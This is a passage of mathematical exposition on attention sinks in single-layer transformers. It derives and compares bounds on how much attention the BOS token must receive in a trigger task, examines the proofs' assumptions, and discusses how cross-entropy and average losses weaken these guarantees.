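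### Positions after the trigger

An ordinary token after the trigger can attend to the trigger token as well, so the proof has to limit that weight separately. Put a trigger token $t$ at position 2. The target is then $t$ itself, whose second coordinate is 1. The BOS term and the permitted error are at most $\eta$ each, so the term $\alpha_{22}Vt$ must have a second coordinate of at least $1 - 2\eta$. Since the weight is at most 1,

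$$\|V t\| \ge 1 - 2\eta.$$

Next, add an ordinary token at position 3, where the target is zero. By the same addition as before, the weight on the trigger times the length of $Vt$ is at most $4\eta$. Dividing by the lower bound on $\|Vt\|$ and going back to long sequences gives

$$\alpha_{ij} \le \frac{4\eta}{1 - 2\eta} \quad \text{for every position } i > j.$$

| Worst-case loss $\eta$ | Limit on later attention to the trigger |
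|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 |
| 0.001 | 0.0040 |

Unlike Theorem 1, this bound is explicit. It holds for every allowed input, and it doesn't depend on the length, the dimension or the distribution of the content. It becomes useless at $\eta = 1/6$, where it reaches 1.

Suppose now that positions after the trigger give at least $\varepsilon_0$ of their attention to tokens other than BOS. Once the loss is small enough, the trigger receives at most half of that attention, so at least $\varepsilon_0/2$ goes to ordinary tokens. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence, which turns the problem into one about positions before the trigger.

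Suppose the sequence is BOS, $a$, $t$, $b$, $c$, $d$, with the trigger $t$ at position 3, and $c$ gives 80% of its attention to BOS, 4% to the trigger, and a total of 16% to the ordinary tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$. Moving the trigger to the end gives BOS, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $t$, so $c$ can no longer attend to it. Removing a key can only raise the other weights. The ordinary tokens' total rises to 16.7%, and the weight on BOS rises to 83.3%, which is still well below 100%.

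The new sequence is as likely as the old one, because every trigger position is equally likely and the content draws are independent with the same distribution. So if attention had some fixed probability of failing to concentrate on BOS after the trigger, it would also have some fixed probability of failing before the trigger, which the first part of the proof rules out.

### The same task without normalisation

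Ran-Milo also shows that a layer without softmax can solve the task perfectly and give BOS no attention. It replaces each negative score with zero, an operation called ReLU, and divides by the number of visible positions other than BOS:

$$\alpha_{ik} = \frac{\max(0,\, s_{ik})}{\max(i-1,\, 1)}.$$

Let $V$ be the identity matrix, so that every value vector equals its token vector, and let $B = e_2(e_2 + e_3)^\top$. The score $s_{ik}$ is then the second coordinate of $x_i$ times the sum of the second and third coordinates of $x_k$. An ordinary token has a second coordinate of zero, so its scores, weights and output are all zero. For the trigger, the score is 1 for every token except BOS, where it is 0. Dividing by $j - 1$ turns each score of 1 into a weight of $1/(j-1)$, so the output is exactly the required average, and the worst-case loss is zero.

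The softmax proof first shows that the value vector of BOS must be tiny, because position 1 has to attend to itself. This step fails for the ReLU layer, because position 1 can give itself zero attention weight. The value vector of BOS in this layer is $e_1$, which has length 1, and the loss is still zero.

The ReLU layer needs the division by $i - 1$ to compute averages, because without it, doubling the sequence would double the layer's output but leave the average unchanged. Ran-Milo points out that the division would be unnecessary if the target were a sum instead of an average, and that dividing softmax weights in the same way would not remove the need for BOS.

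Unlike softmax weights, ReLU attention weights can be exactly zero and don't have to sum to 1. Either difference could matter, so it helps to compare two other rules that each have only one of them. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from the scores and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to 1. Softmax with 1 added to the denominator gives weights that are never exactly zero but can all be tiny.

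| Rule | Allows weights of exactly zero | Weights must sum to 1 | Small loss requires attention on BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | yes | yes |
| Sparsemax | yes | yes | yes |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | no | no | no |
| ReLU with division | yes | no | no |

The sparsemax row follows from a footnote in which Ran-Milo extends the analysis to any attention rule that meets two conditions: the weights at each position sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a key never raises the weight on an existing one. Sparsemax meets both, because its weights sum to 1 and an extra key can never lower its threshold. For the third row, let ordinary tokens give every position a score of $-c$, and let the trigger give $-c$ to BOS and $c$ to every other position. With a $V$ that erases BOS, the loss and the attention on BOS both go to zero as $c$ grows.

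ReLU attention with division meets the second condition, since an extra key only increases the divisor, but it fails the first because its weights have no fixed total. So the fixed total makes attention to BOS necessary in this task. The ReLU construction shows only that a layer without a fixed total can avoid attending to BOS. If $V$ erases BOS, a ReLU layer can also give BOS any amount of attention at ordinary positions without affecting the loss.

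The footnote gives no proof, and the conclusion needs rewording when the weights sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.5, for example, BOS can't receive a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$, but the other tokens' weights must still become small. The proof also assumes that no weight exceeds 1, which the two conditions don't guarantee.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The reduction to short inputs and the step that moves the trigger to the end both assume that the score between two tokens doesn't depend on their positions. Many language models violate this assumption. If a model adds a position vector to each token, the same word has a different vector at position 9 than at position 2. Rotary embeddings make the score depend on the distance between the two tokens, so deleting the tokens between them changes the score.

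Súkeník and colleagues criticise a related requirement on the data, which is that any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in a sequence must also be able to occur at positions 2 and 3. The reduction requires this. The trigger task satisfies it by design, but natural text may not.

The theorem doesn't depend on this reduction. In an appendix, Súkeník and colleagues prove the same result for any non-negative weights that sum to 1, even if they depend on position or on the whole input. They bound $V$ from below using the trigger outputs. They pick a few inputs whose targets together span every direction in which the non-BOS tokens can lie, so a layer that gets close to all of these targets can't have a $V$ that shrinks any of those directions very much. The sink then follows from the half-space argument described earlier, for every allowed input and with an explicit rate. The value vectors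 still carry no position information in this version.

Ran-Milo needs the content to be continuous only to find two nearly erased tokens that differ by a known amount. If the content came from a finite list, the erased set might contain only one token, with nothing to compare it to.

But one token is enough if we also use the case where the trigger is at position 2. There the target is $t$, whose third coordinate is zero, so the third coordinate of $\alpha_{22}Vt$ is at most $2\eta$ in size. Putting an ordinary token $z$ in front of $t$ can only lower the trigger's weight on itself, so the third coordinate of $\alpha_{33}Vt$ is at most $2\eta$ as well. The target now has a third coordinate of 1/2. BOS can supply at most $\eta$ of it, the trigger at most $2\eta$, and the permitted error covers another $\eta$. The rest must come from $z$:

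$$\|V z\| \ge \tfrac12 - 4\eta \quad \text{for every ordinary token } z.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, every ordinary token, without exception, has a value vector of length at least 0.496. The two-token argument could not rule out that $V$ shrinks up to 24% of ordinary tokens to length 0.04 or less. This argument does, and it doesn't require a continuous distribution.

The theorem is false for layers with two heads. The limits above all come from a single weighted average, but the outputs of several heads add up, and a small total doesn't mean that each output is small. Suppose one head always averages all the tokens except BOS. A second head uses the negative of the first head's value matrix and averages the same tokens at ordinary positions, so the two outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to BOS, whose value vector is zero, and only the first head's average remains. This layer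 can make the loss as small as we like while giving BOS almost no attention at ordinary positions, so a sink appears only at the trigger.

Theorem 1 leaves out the residual connection, so its target is what the attention layer should add to the residual stream. If the target were instead for the residual stream after this addition, the layer would have to output $-e_1$ at position 1 to reach zero, and the first step of the proof would no longer show that the BOS value vector is small.

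*Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) includes the residual connection in a similar lemma, so a layer that should preserve the vector $h$ at a position must add a vector close to zero. The lemma assumes that every value vector outside the sink has length at least $\mu$, and that their weighted average has length at least $c\mu$ for some positive $c$. These assumptions rule out value vectors that shrink or cancel, whereas in the trigger task the small loss rules them out.

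The proof assumes a bound on the worst-case loss because it evaluates the layer on specific inputs, such as BOS followed by one particular $z$ and one particular $t$. When the content is continuous, each such input has probability zero, so a bound on the average loss would not limit the error on it.

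## How fast attention must concentrate as the error falls

Ran-Milo's theorem promises that BOS gets 99% of the attention once the worst-case loss is small enough, but "small enough" could mean 0.01 or one in a billion. Súkeník and colleagues supply the missing rate. Their Theorem E.1 gives two constants for the trigger task, $C$ and $\eta_0$, such that every layer with a worst-case loss of $\eta \le \eta_0$ satisfies

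$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - C\eta$$

at every non-trigger position $i$ of every allowed input. The attention outside BOS must therefore shrink at least in proportion to the loss. The constants depend on the dimension $n$ and on the values the content can take, but not on the length of the sequence.

No valid bound can fall faster than $C\eta$ as $\eta$ shrinks. In the simple solution above, ordinary tokens give BOS a score of $c$ and everything else a score of 0. The loss and the attention outside BOS then both fall like $e^{-c}$, so their ratio stays the same. With four positions, five dimensions and content between −1 and 1, the largest attention mass outside BOS is about 0.63 times the worst-case loss. The smallest valid $C$ for that case is therefore at least about 0.63, though the proof may give a larger one.

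### From trigger outputs to a bound on the value matrix

The proof bounds $V$ from below using inputs, called witnesses, whose targets span the space in which the non-BOS tokens can lie. This space has dimension $r = n - 1$, so the proof needs $r$ witnesses.

We build the witnesses from any two values that the content can have, such as 0 and 1. Four inputs are enough when $n = 5$.

| Tokens after BOS, up to the trigger | Trigger position | Target there |
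|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |

Let $Y$ be the matrix with these targets as its columns, and let $s$ be its smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which $Y$ multiplies the length of a coefficient vector. Here $s$ is 0.402; it would be zero if the targets were linearly dependent.

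At the trigger position of each witness, the layer's output is the contribution of BOS plus $Vz$, where $z$ is the sum of the other token vectors weighted by attention. The output is within $\eta$ of the target, and the BOS value vector has length at most $\eta$, so $Vz$ is within $2\eta$ of the target. However the layer attends, the weights in $z$ are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so the length of $z$ is at most $R$, the length of the longest token vector in the witnesses.

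Collect the $r$ vectors $z$ as the columns of a matrix $Z$. Each column of $VZ$ is within $2\eta$ of the matching column of $Y$, so the difference between the two matrices stretches no list by more than $2\sqrt r\,\eta$. A standard inequality for singular values (Weyl's) states that adding a matrix $E$ to another matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest stretch of $E$. The smallest singular value of $VZ$ is therefore at least

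$$s - 2\sqrt r\,\eta,$$

which is at least $s/2$ as long as $\eta \le \eta_0 = s/(4\sqrt r)$.

Since this is positive, the columns of $Z$ are independent, and combinations of them reach every vector in the space. Each column has length at most $R$, so $Z$ stretches a list by at most $R\sqrt r$. The product $VZ$ stretches it by at least $s/2$. So $V$ must preserve at least a fraction

$$\mu = \frac{s}{2R\sqrt r}$$

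of the length of every vector in the space. In the example, $R = \sqrt 2$ and $\mu = 0.071$, so $V$ can't shrink any direction to less than 7.1% of its length.

The rest is the half-space argument from the section on the basic bound, which uses the vector $h$ whose dot product with every token vector after BOS is 1. With this value of $\mu$, it limits the attention mass $m$ outside BOS at every non-trigger position to

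$$m \le \frac{2\sqrt2\,\eta}{\mu} = C\eta, \qquad C = \frac{4R\sqrt{2r}}{s}.$$

### How large the constant is

For $n = 5$ and witnesses with contents 0 and 1, $C$ is $4 \times \sqrt2 \times \sqrt8 / 0.402$, or about 40. BOS must then receive at least 96% of the attention if the worst-case loss is 0.001, but only at least 60% if the loss is 0.01.

The theorem holds for $\eta$ up to $\eta_0$, which is about 0.05 here, but its guarantee is empty once $\eta$ reaches $1/C$, or 0.025. For any choice of witnesses, $1/C$ is smaller than $\eta_0$. Multiplying the two formulas gives $C\eta_0 = R\sqrt2$, which is more than 1 because every token vector has length at least 1. The condition $\eta \le \eta_0$ therefore never matters in practice.

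The constant $C$ is larger in higher dimensions. For $n = 16$, $s$ falls to 0.249 and $C$ rises to about 125, so a loss of 0.001 guarantees 87.5% and a loss of 0.01 guarantees nothing. Ran-Milo's experiments used 16 dimensions and stopped training at errors of about 0.01, so this theorem doesn't account for the sinks in those models. With the same kind of witnesses, $C$ is close to $8n$ when $n$ is large. At 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, $C$ is about 6,100, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the attention unless the loss is below 0.00016.

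These figures also depend on the witnesses. The contents can be any two values that the distribution allows, and they affect both $R$ and $s$. For $n = 5$:

| Contents of the witnesses | $R$ | $s$ | $C$ | Guarantee at $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.402 | 39.8 | 60% |
| 0 and 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.270 | 46.8 | 53% |
| −1 and 1 | 1.73 | 0.335 | 58.5 | 41% |

Contents that are close together make the targets nearly parallel, which lowers $s$. Large contents make the token vectors longer, which raises $R$. The witnesses appear only in the proof, so if the distribution allows all of these values, all three guarantees hold for the same layer and we can use the best one.

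Part of the constant comes from replacing $s - 2\sqrt r\,\eta$ with its lower bound $s/2$. Keeping the original expression raises the guarantee at $\eta = 0.01$ from 60% to 78% for $n = 5$, and from nothing to 9.5% for $n = 16$. It also halves the constant as $\eta$ goes to zero.

Even so, the bound is far from the attention weights of an actual layer. Take the simple solution with $c = 10$, four positions, five dimensions and content between −1 and 1. Its worst-case loss is 0.00022, for which the theorem guarantees BOS 99.1% of the attention. The lowest share BOS receives at an ordinary position is 99.986%, so the theorem's limit on the remaining attention is about 64 times the largest amount that actually remains. Most of the gap comes from $\mu$, because the proof allows for a $V$ that shrinks some direction to 7.1% of its length, but $V$ doesn't shrink any direction in this solution.

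### What the proof assumes about the weights

The steps above use only the facts that the weights are non-negative, that they sum to 1, and that position 1 can attend only to itself.

| | Ran-Milo, Theorem 1 | Súkeník and colleagues, Theorem E.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | softmax of scores that ignore position | any non-negative weights that sum to 1 |
| What the proof needs from the content | a bounded density | two different values |
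| Inputs covered | all but a share δ | all |
| Loss needed for a BOS weight of 1 − ε | unspecified | ε/C |
| Does that loss depend on sequence length? | yes | no |

Theorem E.1 keeps the assumption that the content has a density, but the proof uses it only to find two different values for the witnesses. The proof would also work if each content coordinate were set by a coin toss.

The constant in the general proof grows with the dimension because the proof also has to cover layers that softmax would not allow. When the weights come from softmax and the scores ignore position, as Ran-Milo assumes, a different argument gives a constant that doesn't grow with the dimension. It starts from the bound $\|Vz\| \ge \tfrac12 - 4\eta$ for every ordinary token $z$, which came from the third coordinate of the output at the trigger. The same reasoning shows that the third coordinate of $Vz$ is itself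 at least $\tfrac12 - 4\eta$, so all ordinary tokens' value vectors lie on the same side of a plane, well away from zero.

At a position before the trigger, suppose that ordinary tokens have a total attention mass of $m$. They contribute at least $m(\tfrac12 - 4\eta)$ to the third coordinate of the output. BOS can offset at most $\eta$ of that, and the permitted error covers another $\eta$, so

$$m \le \frac{4\eta}{1 - 8\eta}.$$

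After the trigger, ordinary tokens obey the same limit, because moving the trigger to the end of the sequence can only raise their weights. The trigger itself gets at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$. Adding the two limits gives, at every non-trigger position,

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \frac{8\eta}{1-8\eta}.$$

| Worst-case loss $\eta$ | Theorem E.1, $n = 5$ | Theorem E.1, $n = 16$ | Softmax with scores that ignore position, any $n$ |
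|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 96.0% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.005 | 80.1% | 37.7% | 95.8% |
| 0.01 | 60.2% | none | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 20.3% | none | 81.0% |

A constant of about 8 is enough for Ran-Milo's layer in any dimension, so the trigger task itself does not force $C$ to grow with the dimension. It is unclear whether a layer with arbitrary weights could behave as badly in high dimensions as Theorem E.1 allows, because the proof gives only an upper limit.

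### When a no-op can only be a sink

The trigger task is one case of a more general result. Proposition 6.1 of Súkeník and colleagues concerns a head that sees two kinds of token. For a dormant token, the head must output zero. For a copy-paste token, it must output the vector of some earlier token other than BOS. Token vectors can include position information, so the same word may be dormant at one position and copy-paste at another. The proposition makes three assumptions:

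- The value vector of BOS is exactly zero.
- The outputs that the head produces span as many dimensions as the token vectors that it receives.
- In every sequence, the token vectors after BOS are either linearly independent or lie strictly on one side of some plane through zero.

Under these assumptions, a head that produces all the required outputs exactly must give BOS all of the attention at every dormant token.

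Every output is $V$ applied to a combination of token vectors, so if $V$ sent any non-zero vector in their span to zero, the outputs would span fewer dimensions than the inputs. The second assumption rules this out. A dormant token's output is zero and BOS contributes nothing to it, so $V$ sends the attention-weighted sum of the other token vectors to zero, and the sum itself must be zero. Vectors that are independent, or that all lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, can't add up to zero with non-negative weights unless all the weights are zero, so the dormant token attends only to BOS.

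Theorem C.1 extends this to heads whose non-zero outputs need not be copies of earlier tokens. The theorem is stated for a global optimum of a training loss that includes a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, but the argument above doesn't use optimality. Súkeník and colleagues need optimality to prove the converse, that a head with a sink must output something non-zero for some token. If the head always output zero, setting all its matrices to zero would leave the outputs unchanged and lower the penalty.

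**The rank condition** rules out value vectors that are zero. Suppose the token vectors are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the head only has to copy $(1,0,0)$. Then $V$ can erase the second coordinate, so the token $(0,1,0)$ can output zero by attending to itself instead of BOS. If the head must sometimes copy $(0,1,0)$ too, $V$ cannot erase that coordinate. The condition therefore requires every direction in the inputs to matter for some output.

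Súkeník and colleagues estimate how much data this takes when copy-paste tokens copy the token just before them. If the inputs span $D$ dimensions and each is equally likely, the expected number of examples is roughly $D \ln D$, as in the coupon collector problem. For $D = 768$ that is about 5,100. If some directions occur only at certain positions in a context of $T$ tokens, the estimate becomes $D(\ln D + \ln T)$, or about 10,400 for $T = 1024$. Language models are trained on far more data than this. But the estimate assumes that the head's task is to copy, and a given head in a real model may not need every direction.

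**The half-space condition** prevents tokens from cancelling each other, as two tokens with the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ can. The rank condition doesn't prevent this, since $V$ can leave both vectors unchanged.

Linear independence, the alternative in the third assumption, is a special case of the half-space condition. For any independent vectors, there is a vector $u$ whose dot product with each of them is 1, so they all lie on the same side of a plane. Independence can't hold once a sequence has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, but the half-space condition can hold at any length. In the trigger task, $h$ ensures that the half-space condition holds.

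Both conditions either hold or fail, which is enough when the outputs are exact but not when the loss is small but nonzero. The vectors $(1, 0.01)$ and $(-1, 0.01)$ are independent and lie strictly on one side of a plane, so an exact no-op requires a sink. But if $V$ leaves them unchanged, equal weights give an output of $(0, 0.01)$, so a layer with an allowed error of 0.01 does not need to attend to BOS at all.

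To get a rate, we have to replace each yes-or-no condition with a number. Let $\kappa$ be the distance from zero to the nearest weighted average of the non-BOS token vectors. If a task has witnesses whose targets span the space of those vectors, and the BOS value vector has length at most $\eta$, the steps of Theorem E.1 give

$$m \le \frac{4R\sqrt r}{s\,\kappa}\,\eta \qquad \text{for } \eta \le \frac{s}{4\sqrt r}.$$

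The rank condition corresponds to $s > 0$ and the half-space condition to $\kappa > 0$. In the trigger task, $\kappa$ is at least $1/\sqrt2$, which recovers the constant $C$. In the example with two nearly opposite vectors, $\kappa$ is 0.01, which makes the constant at least 70 times larger for the same $R$, $r$ and $s$.

**The assumption about BOS** rules out cancellation between BOS and the other tokens, which the half-space condition doesn't do because it leaves BOS out. If BOS has the value vector $(-1, 0)$ and every other token has $(1, 0)$, a dormant token can output exactly zero by giving BOS only half of its attention. In the trigger task, the target of zero at position 1 forces the BOS value vector to be small. Proposition 6.1 has no such target and assumes the BOS value vector is zero. Súkeník and colleagues justify this assumption by citing earlier measurements on trained models.

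Fesser and colleagues point out that a single BOS value vector would have to offset the contribution of the other tokens at every no-op position. This works in the example only because all the other value vectors are the same.

A BOS value vector that is small but not zero weakens the conclusion gradually. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, allow it to have a length of up to $c_0$. They assume that every other value vector extends at least $c_1$ in some shared direction. If the output has length at most $\delta$, with $\delta < c_1$, then BOS gets at least

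$$\frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}$$

of the attention. This is the basic bound with $\rho = c_0$ and $g = c_1$. For $c_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed share is 99% when $c_0 = 0$, 90% when $c_0 = 0.1$ and 66% when $c_0 = 0.5$. Luo and colleagues study models with a second softmax that mixes the outputs of earlier layers, and they prove the same inequality for its weights, with layers in place of tokens. In both cases they assume the margin $c_1$, whereas Theorem E.1 derives a margin from the outputs that the task requires.

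## What changes with cross-entropy and average losses

The sink guarantees for the trigger task assume a small worst-case loss, but training minimises an average loss, which can be small even when a few inputs have large errors. Language models also train on cross-entropy, which sets no fixed target for the layer's output. A layer with large value vectors can then reach a low loss while most of its attention goes to the wrong tokens.

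### From an average to single inputs

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average loss into a bound on the error at most positions. If a non-negative quantity has average $A$, it is at least $t$ in at most a fraction $A/t$ of cases. So if the mean squared loss is $q$, the output error is at least $e$ at no more than a fraction $q/e^2$ of positions, counted over all inputs. For $q = 0.0001$, at most 1% of positions have an error of 0.1 or more. At the remaining 99% or more, the basic bound limits the distractors to 10% of the attention if the separation is 1 and the matching value vectors equal the target.

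The average attention mass has a better bound. The basic bound is linear in the error, so we can average both sides. The average error is at most $\sqrt q$, so if the separation is at least $g$ everywhere, the average distractor mass is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt q + \rho}{g + \rho},$$

which is 1% in this example.

Both results weight every position equally, so the error at rare but important positions can be much larger than the average. In a trigger task with 16 positions, the trigger position could account for all of the loss, and its mean squared error would then be 16 times the average.

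A small average loss can guarantee a small loss on every input only if there is a limit on how rare an input can be. With $N$ training examples, no example can have a loss above $N$ times the average, because the other losses can't be negative. Likewise, an input with probability $p$ has a loss of at most the average divided by $p$. For squared error with $N$ examples, no example can have a root-mean-square error above $\sqrt{Nq}$. The earlier model that fails on one of 10,000 inputs reaches this limit. If the inputs are continuous, each has probability zero, so the average doesn't limit the loss on any single input.

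### The trigger task with an average loss

These tools give a version of Súkeník and colleagues' sink theorem for the mean squared loss. Suppose that $n = 5$, $L = 16$, and a fair coin sets each content coordinate to 0 or 1. Each complete input has probability about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, so the bound on the worst-case loss is about $508{,}000\sqrt q$, which is useless for any realistic $q$.

But the lower bound on $V$ requires accurate outputs only at the four witnesses, which end at position 2 or 3. Because of the causal mask, later tokens don't affect these outputs, so the rarest witness has probability 1/240. The loss averages over 16 positions, so the error at that witness is at most $\sqrt{16 \times 240\,q}$, or about $62\sqrt q$. The output at position 1 is the BOS value vector in every input, so that vector has length at most $\sqrt{16q} = 4\sqrt q$.

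For $q = 10^{-8}$, the witness errors are at most 0.0062, small enough that, as before, $V$ preserves at least 7.1% of every vector's length. The half-space argument then shows that the attention outside BOS at each non-trigger position is at most about 20 times the sum of the error at that position and the length of the BOS value vector. The average of this bound over non-trigger positions is about $100\sqrt q$, or 1%. The sink therefore doesn't depend on a bound on the worst-case loss, although individual inputs can now be exceptions.

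### What the training examples leave open

If 128 fresh, randomly drawn inputs all have errors below 0.01, then with 95% confidence at most 2.3% of inputs have larger errors. Ran-Milo checked batches of this size, but training stopped at the first batch that passed, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies.

Without fresh inputs, a guarantee has to come from the structure of the model, such as the chains of score comparisons that Wu and colleagues use. If token C never appears in a training context with a particular query, its score for that query can take any value without affecting the training loss. In a new context containing C, that query could then put all its attention on C.

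Suppose the smallest score gap in training, $r$, is positive, and chains connect the correct token to every other token in the new context. The gaps add up along each chain, so the correct token's score exceeds every other token's score by at least $r$. With $L$ tokens in the context, the wrong tokens together get at most $(L-1)e^{-r}$ of the attention. For $r = 10$ and 101 tokens, that is at most 0.45%.

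### Cross-entropy in a one-layer model

The vocabulary in this model has $K$ tokens, whose vectors are orthonormal. Each token predicts one label, and no two predict the same one. Every training context contains the correct token, which is the one that predicts the actual next token.

Training has two phases. In the first, the prediction matrix learns the labels from contexts of a single token, where the attention weight is always 1. Wu and colleagues show that the logit of each token's own label ends up exactly $\Delta$ higher than that of every other label. Logits are the numbers that the final softmax turns into probabilities. In the second phase, the matrix stays fixed while the attention scores train. The matrix also determines the value vectors, so their length is proportional to $\Delta$, which we can call the value scale.

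Let $a_x$ be the total attention weight on all occurrences of token $x$, and let $a$ be this total for the correct token. Averaging the value vectors gives the label of $x$ a logit of $\Delta a_x$, up to a constant that softmax ignores. The loss on one example is therefore

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{x \ne \text{correct}} e^{-\Delta(a - a_x)}\Big).$$

The sum covers all $K - 1$ other tokens in the vocabulary, and $a_x = 0$ for those that are absent from the context. If the correct token gets all the attention, every term is $e^{-\Delta}$, which gives the lowest possible loss for this prediction matrix:

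$$\ell^* = \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

When the correct token gets less than an equal share of the attention, the loss can't be small. The other $K - 1$ tokens share the remaining $1 - a$, so if $a$ is below $1/K$, their average weight is higher than $a$ and the wrong labels have higher logits on average. Wu and colleagues derive

$$\ell \ge \frac{\Delta(1 - Ka)}{K - 1}.$$

To apply this to every training example, they assume an average loss of at most $\log K$, which is the loss of a model that gives all labels the same probability. A single example can then have a loss of up to $N\log K$. If

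$$\Delta \ge 2N(K-1)\log K,$$

the inequality gives $a \ge 1/(2K)$ on every example.

This guarantee is weak, and its condition is demanding. With $K = 64$ and $N = 1024$, the values used in the same paper's experiments, $\Delta$ would have to be at least 537,000 to guarantee the correct token just 0.8% of the attention. By the paper's analysis, with a first step size of 1, about 288 billion steps of the first phase are sufficient to reach such a $\Delta$. These numbers are large mostly because of the factor $N$. If the loss on each example were at most $\log K$, a $\Delta$ of 524 would be enough. Wu and colleagues use the bound to show that the gradient stays large enough for training to continue, and they rely on their analysis of the optimiser to show that attention concentrates.

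### Larger value vectors weaken the constraint

The condition above requires a large $\Delta$, because a large $\Delta$ makes the loss high when the wrong tokens get more attention than the correct one. Once the correct token has more attention than each of the others, a larger $\Delta$ has the opposite effect. This is easiest to see with two labels, where the loss becomes

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta(2a - 1)}\big).$$

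Solving for the weight gives

$$a = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\Delta}\log\frac{1}{e^{\ell} - 1}.$$

| Value scale $\Delta$ | Lowest possible loss | Weight needed for a loss of 0.01 | Weight needed for a loss of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.96 | impossible |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 100 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.52 | 0.53 |

A loss of 0.01 requires the correct label to lead by 4.6 logits, whatever the value scale. The lead is $\Delta(2a-1)$, so with $\Delta = 100$ the correct token needs only 52.3% of the attention, leaving 47.7% for the other token.

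Squared error differs from cross-entropy because its target is a single point. If the value vectors grow while the target stays fixed, the output overshoots unless the attention weights compensate. Under cross-entropy, the correct label's score can exceed the others by any amount, so the outputs with small loss extend indefinitely in the direction of the correct label.

With more than two tokens in the context, the loss can be small even if the correct token gets less than half the attention. For example, with $K = 64$, $\Delta = 100$ and ten different tokens in the context, the loss is 0.0004 when the correct token gets 19% of the attention and the other nine get 9% each. A plot of these weights would show attention spread over ten tokens, although the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.9996.

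Wu and colleagues fix the prediction matrix before they train the attention, and leave joint training to future work. When both are trained, the loss can be lowered by increasing either $\Delta$ or $a$. With two labels, $\Delta = 10$ and $a = 0.6$, the loss is 0.127. Either doubling $\Delta$ or raising $a$ to 0.7 lowers it to 0.018.

Squared error can also allow this kind of trade-off. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) measures a layer's squared loss on a grid of 2,500 combinations of two numbers, one scaling the attention scores and the other scaling the value vectors. In both tasks it shows, the trained weights and a solution derived from theory lie in the same broad valley, where quite different combinations have similar losses.

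### Why excess loss is the better measure

A lower loss can go with less concentrated attention. With two labels and $\Delta = 4$, the lowest possible loss is 0.01815, so a loss of 0.0182 requires the correct token to get at least 99.9% of the attention. With $\Delta = 100$, a loss of 0.01 requires only 52.3%. The excess loss (the loss minus its lowest possible value) is about 0.00005 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the smaller excess loss goes with the stricter requirement on attention.

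Squared error can also have a floor above zero if the parameters outside the attention scores are badly set. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) considers a layer that labels sequences +1 or −1. Its output is an attention-weighted average of learned coefficients, one for each type of token, minus 1. If every coefficient is at least 1, the output is never negative, whatever the attention weights are. Each sequence labelled −1 then has a loss of at least 1/2. Half the sequences have that label, so the expected loss is at least 1/4, and this might be the lowest loss that attention can achieve with those coefficients.

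For the cross-entropy model, Wu and colleagues bound the average excess loss $E$ from both sides. If $\bar m$ is the average attention mass on the wrong tokens, then

$$\kappa\,\bar m \le E \le 2\Delta\,\bar m, \qquad \kappa = \frac{K\Delta}{e^{\Delta} + K - 1}.$$

The lower bound holds because the loss is a convex function of the attention weights, so its graph lies on or above its tangent at any point. At the point where the correct token gets all the attention, the excess loss is zero, and moving weight to any other token raises the tangent at the rate $\kappa$. Both sides of the inequality are averages, so it has no factor of $N$. The limit for a single example is $NE/\kappa$.

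The weakness of this bound is that $\kappa$ falls almost exponentially as the value scale grows. For two labels:

| Value scale $\Delta$ | $\kappa$ | Excess loss that guarantees $\bar m \le 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.00091 | 0.000045 |
| 100 | $7 \times 10^{-42}$ | $4 \times 10^{-43}$ |

No training run could measure an excess loss as small as the last one. This isn't a flaw in the proof. With two labels, the formula for $a$ gives the mass on the wrong token exactly:

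$$1 - a = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\log\frac{e^{\ell} - 1}{e^{\ell^*} - 1}.$$

When both losses are small, the fraction is close to $\ell/\ell^*$, the ratio of the loss to its floor. At $\Delta = 100$, the wrong token still gets 5% of the attention when the loss is only $8 \times 10^{-40}$, because that loss is 22,000 times the floor.

For a large fixed $\Delta$, Wu and colleagues' proof that attention concentrates therefore holds only if the optimiser brings the excess loss to zero.

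### Copying with bounded value vectors

If the value vectors can't grow beyond some limit, the model can reduce the loss further only through attention. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a limit in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* to prove that a one-layer model learns to copy strings of 0s and 1s.

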